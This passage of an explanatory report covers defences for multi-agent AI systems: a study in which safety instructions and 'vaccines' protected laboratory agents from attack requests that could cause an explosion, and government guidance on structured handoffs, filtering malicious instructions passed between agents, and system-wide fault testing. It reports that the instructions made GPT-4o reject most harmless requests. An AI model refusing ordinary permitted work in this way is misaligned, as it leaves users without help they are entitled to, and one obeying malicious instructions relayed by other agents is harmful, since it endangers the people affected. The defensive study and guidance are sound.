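|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
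| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer but led agents to reject a large share of harmless requests. Under the active instruction, the share of harmless requests that one version of GPT-4o accepted fell from 92% to 17%. By a rough calculation, if ten of every thousand unusual requests were attacks, the passive instruction would prevent about one more explosion and cause agents to reject about 345 more harmless requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an explosion would be.

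The vaccines had no such side effect on average, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But they didn't always work. GPT-4o mini avoided the explosion half the time with or without the passive vaccine. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, in one scenario and against simple attacks. Accepting odd requests is also only one part of cooperation. The experiment is better evidence that designers should measure a defence's side effects than that vaccines would protect today's agents.

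### Guidance for operators

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote guidance for the Australian government in August 2026 that deals directly with cascades among agents. To prevent a cascade of errors, they first suggest asking whether the task needs autonomous agents at all, since a fixed sequence of steps may be enough. If it does need them, operators should check the final output against the user's original request, not just check that each agent did its part. They should also look for implausible results between stages and keep copies they can roll back to.

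The guidance particularly emphasises structured handoffs, in which agents fill in set fields instead of writing free text. In one example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes on a plain-text request with no departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the empty field would have made the agent stop and ask. Forms are less effective at preventing false reports than guesses, because they can't detect a field that has been filled in wrongly.

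To counter malicious instructions that spread between agents, Reid and colleagues recommend filtering inputs, giving agents few permissions, restricting them to monitored channels and tagging data with its origin at every handoff. They also suggest having a separate layer reword messages, which may disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. Rewording would invalidate any digital signature on a message, but an operator could keep the signed original in the record and show agents only the reworded version.

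The guidance recommends testing the whole system, since agents that are safe individually may fail when they work together. Operators can deliberately corrupt a message or disable an agent and see whether the group contains the fault. They can also test human reviewers by slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many they catch. The guidance doesn't estimate how much each control reduces the risk, so operators have to find that out from tests like these.

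Much of this advice assumes that one organisation controls every agent. If the road agent belongs to a transport company, the charity can ignore its messages but can't inspect it, restore its memory or withdraw what it has told others. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations agree in advance on shared definitions, joint tests, ways to settle disputes and periods in which either side can cancel an important commitment.
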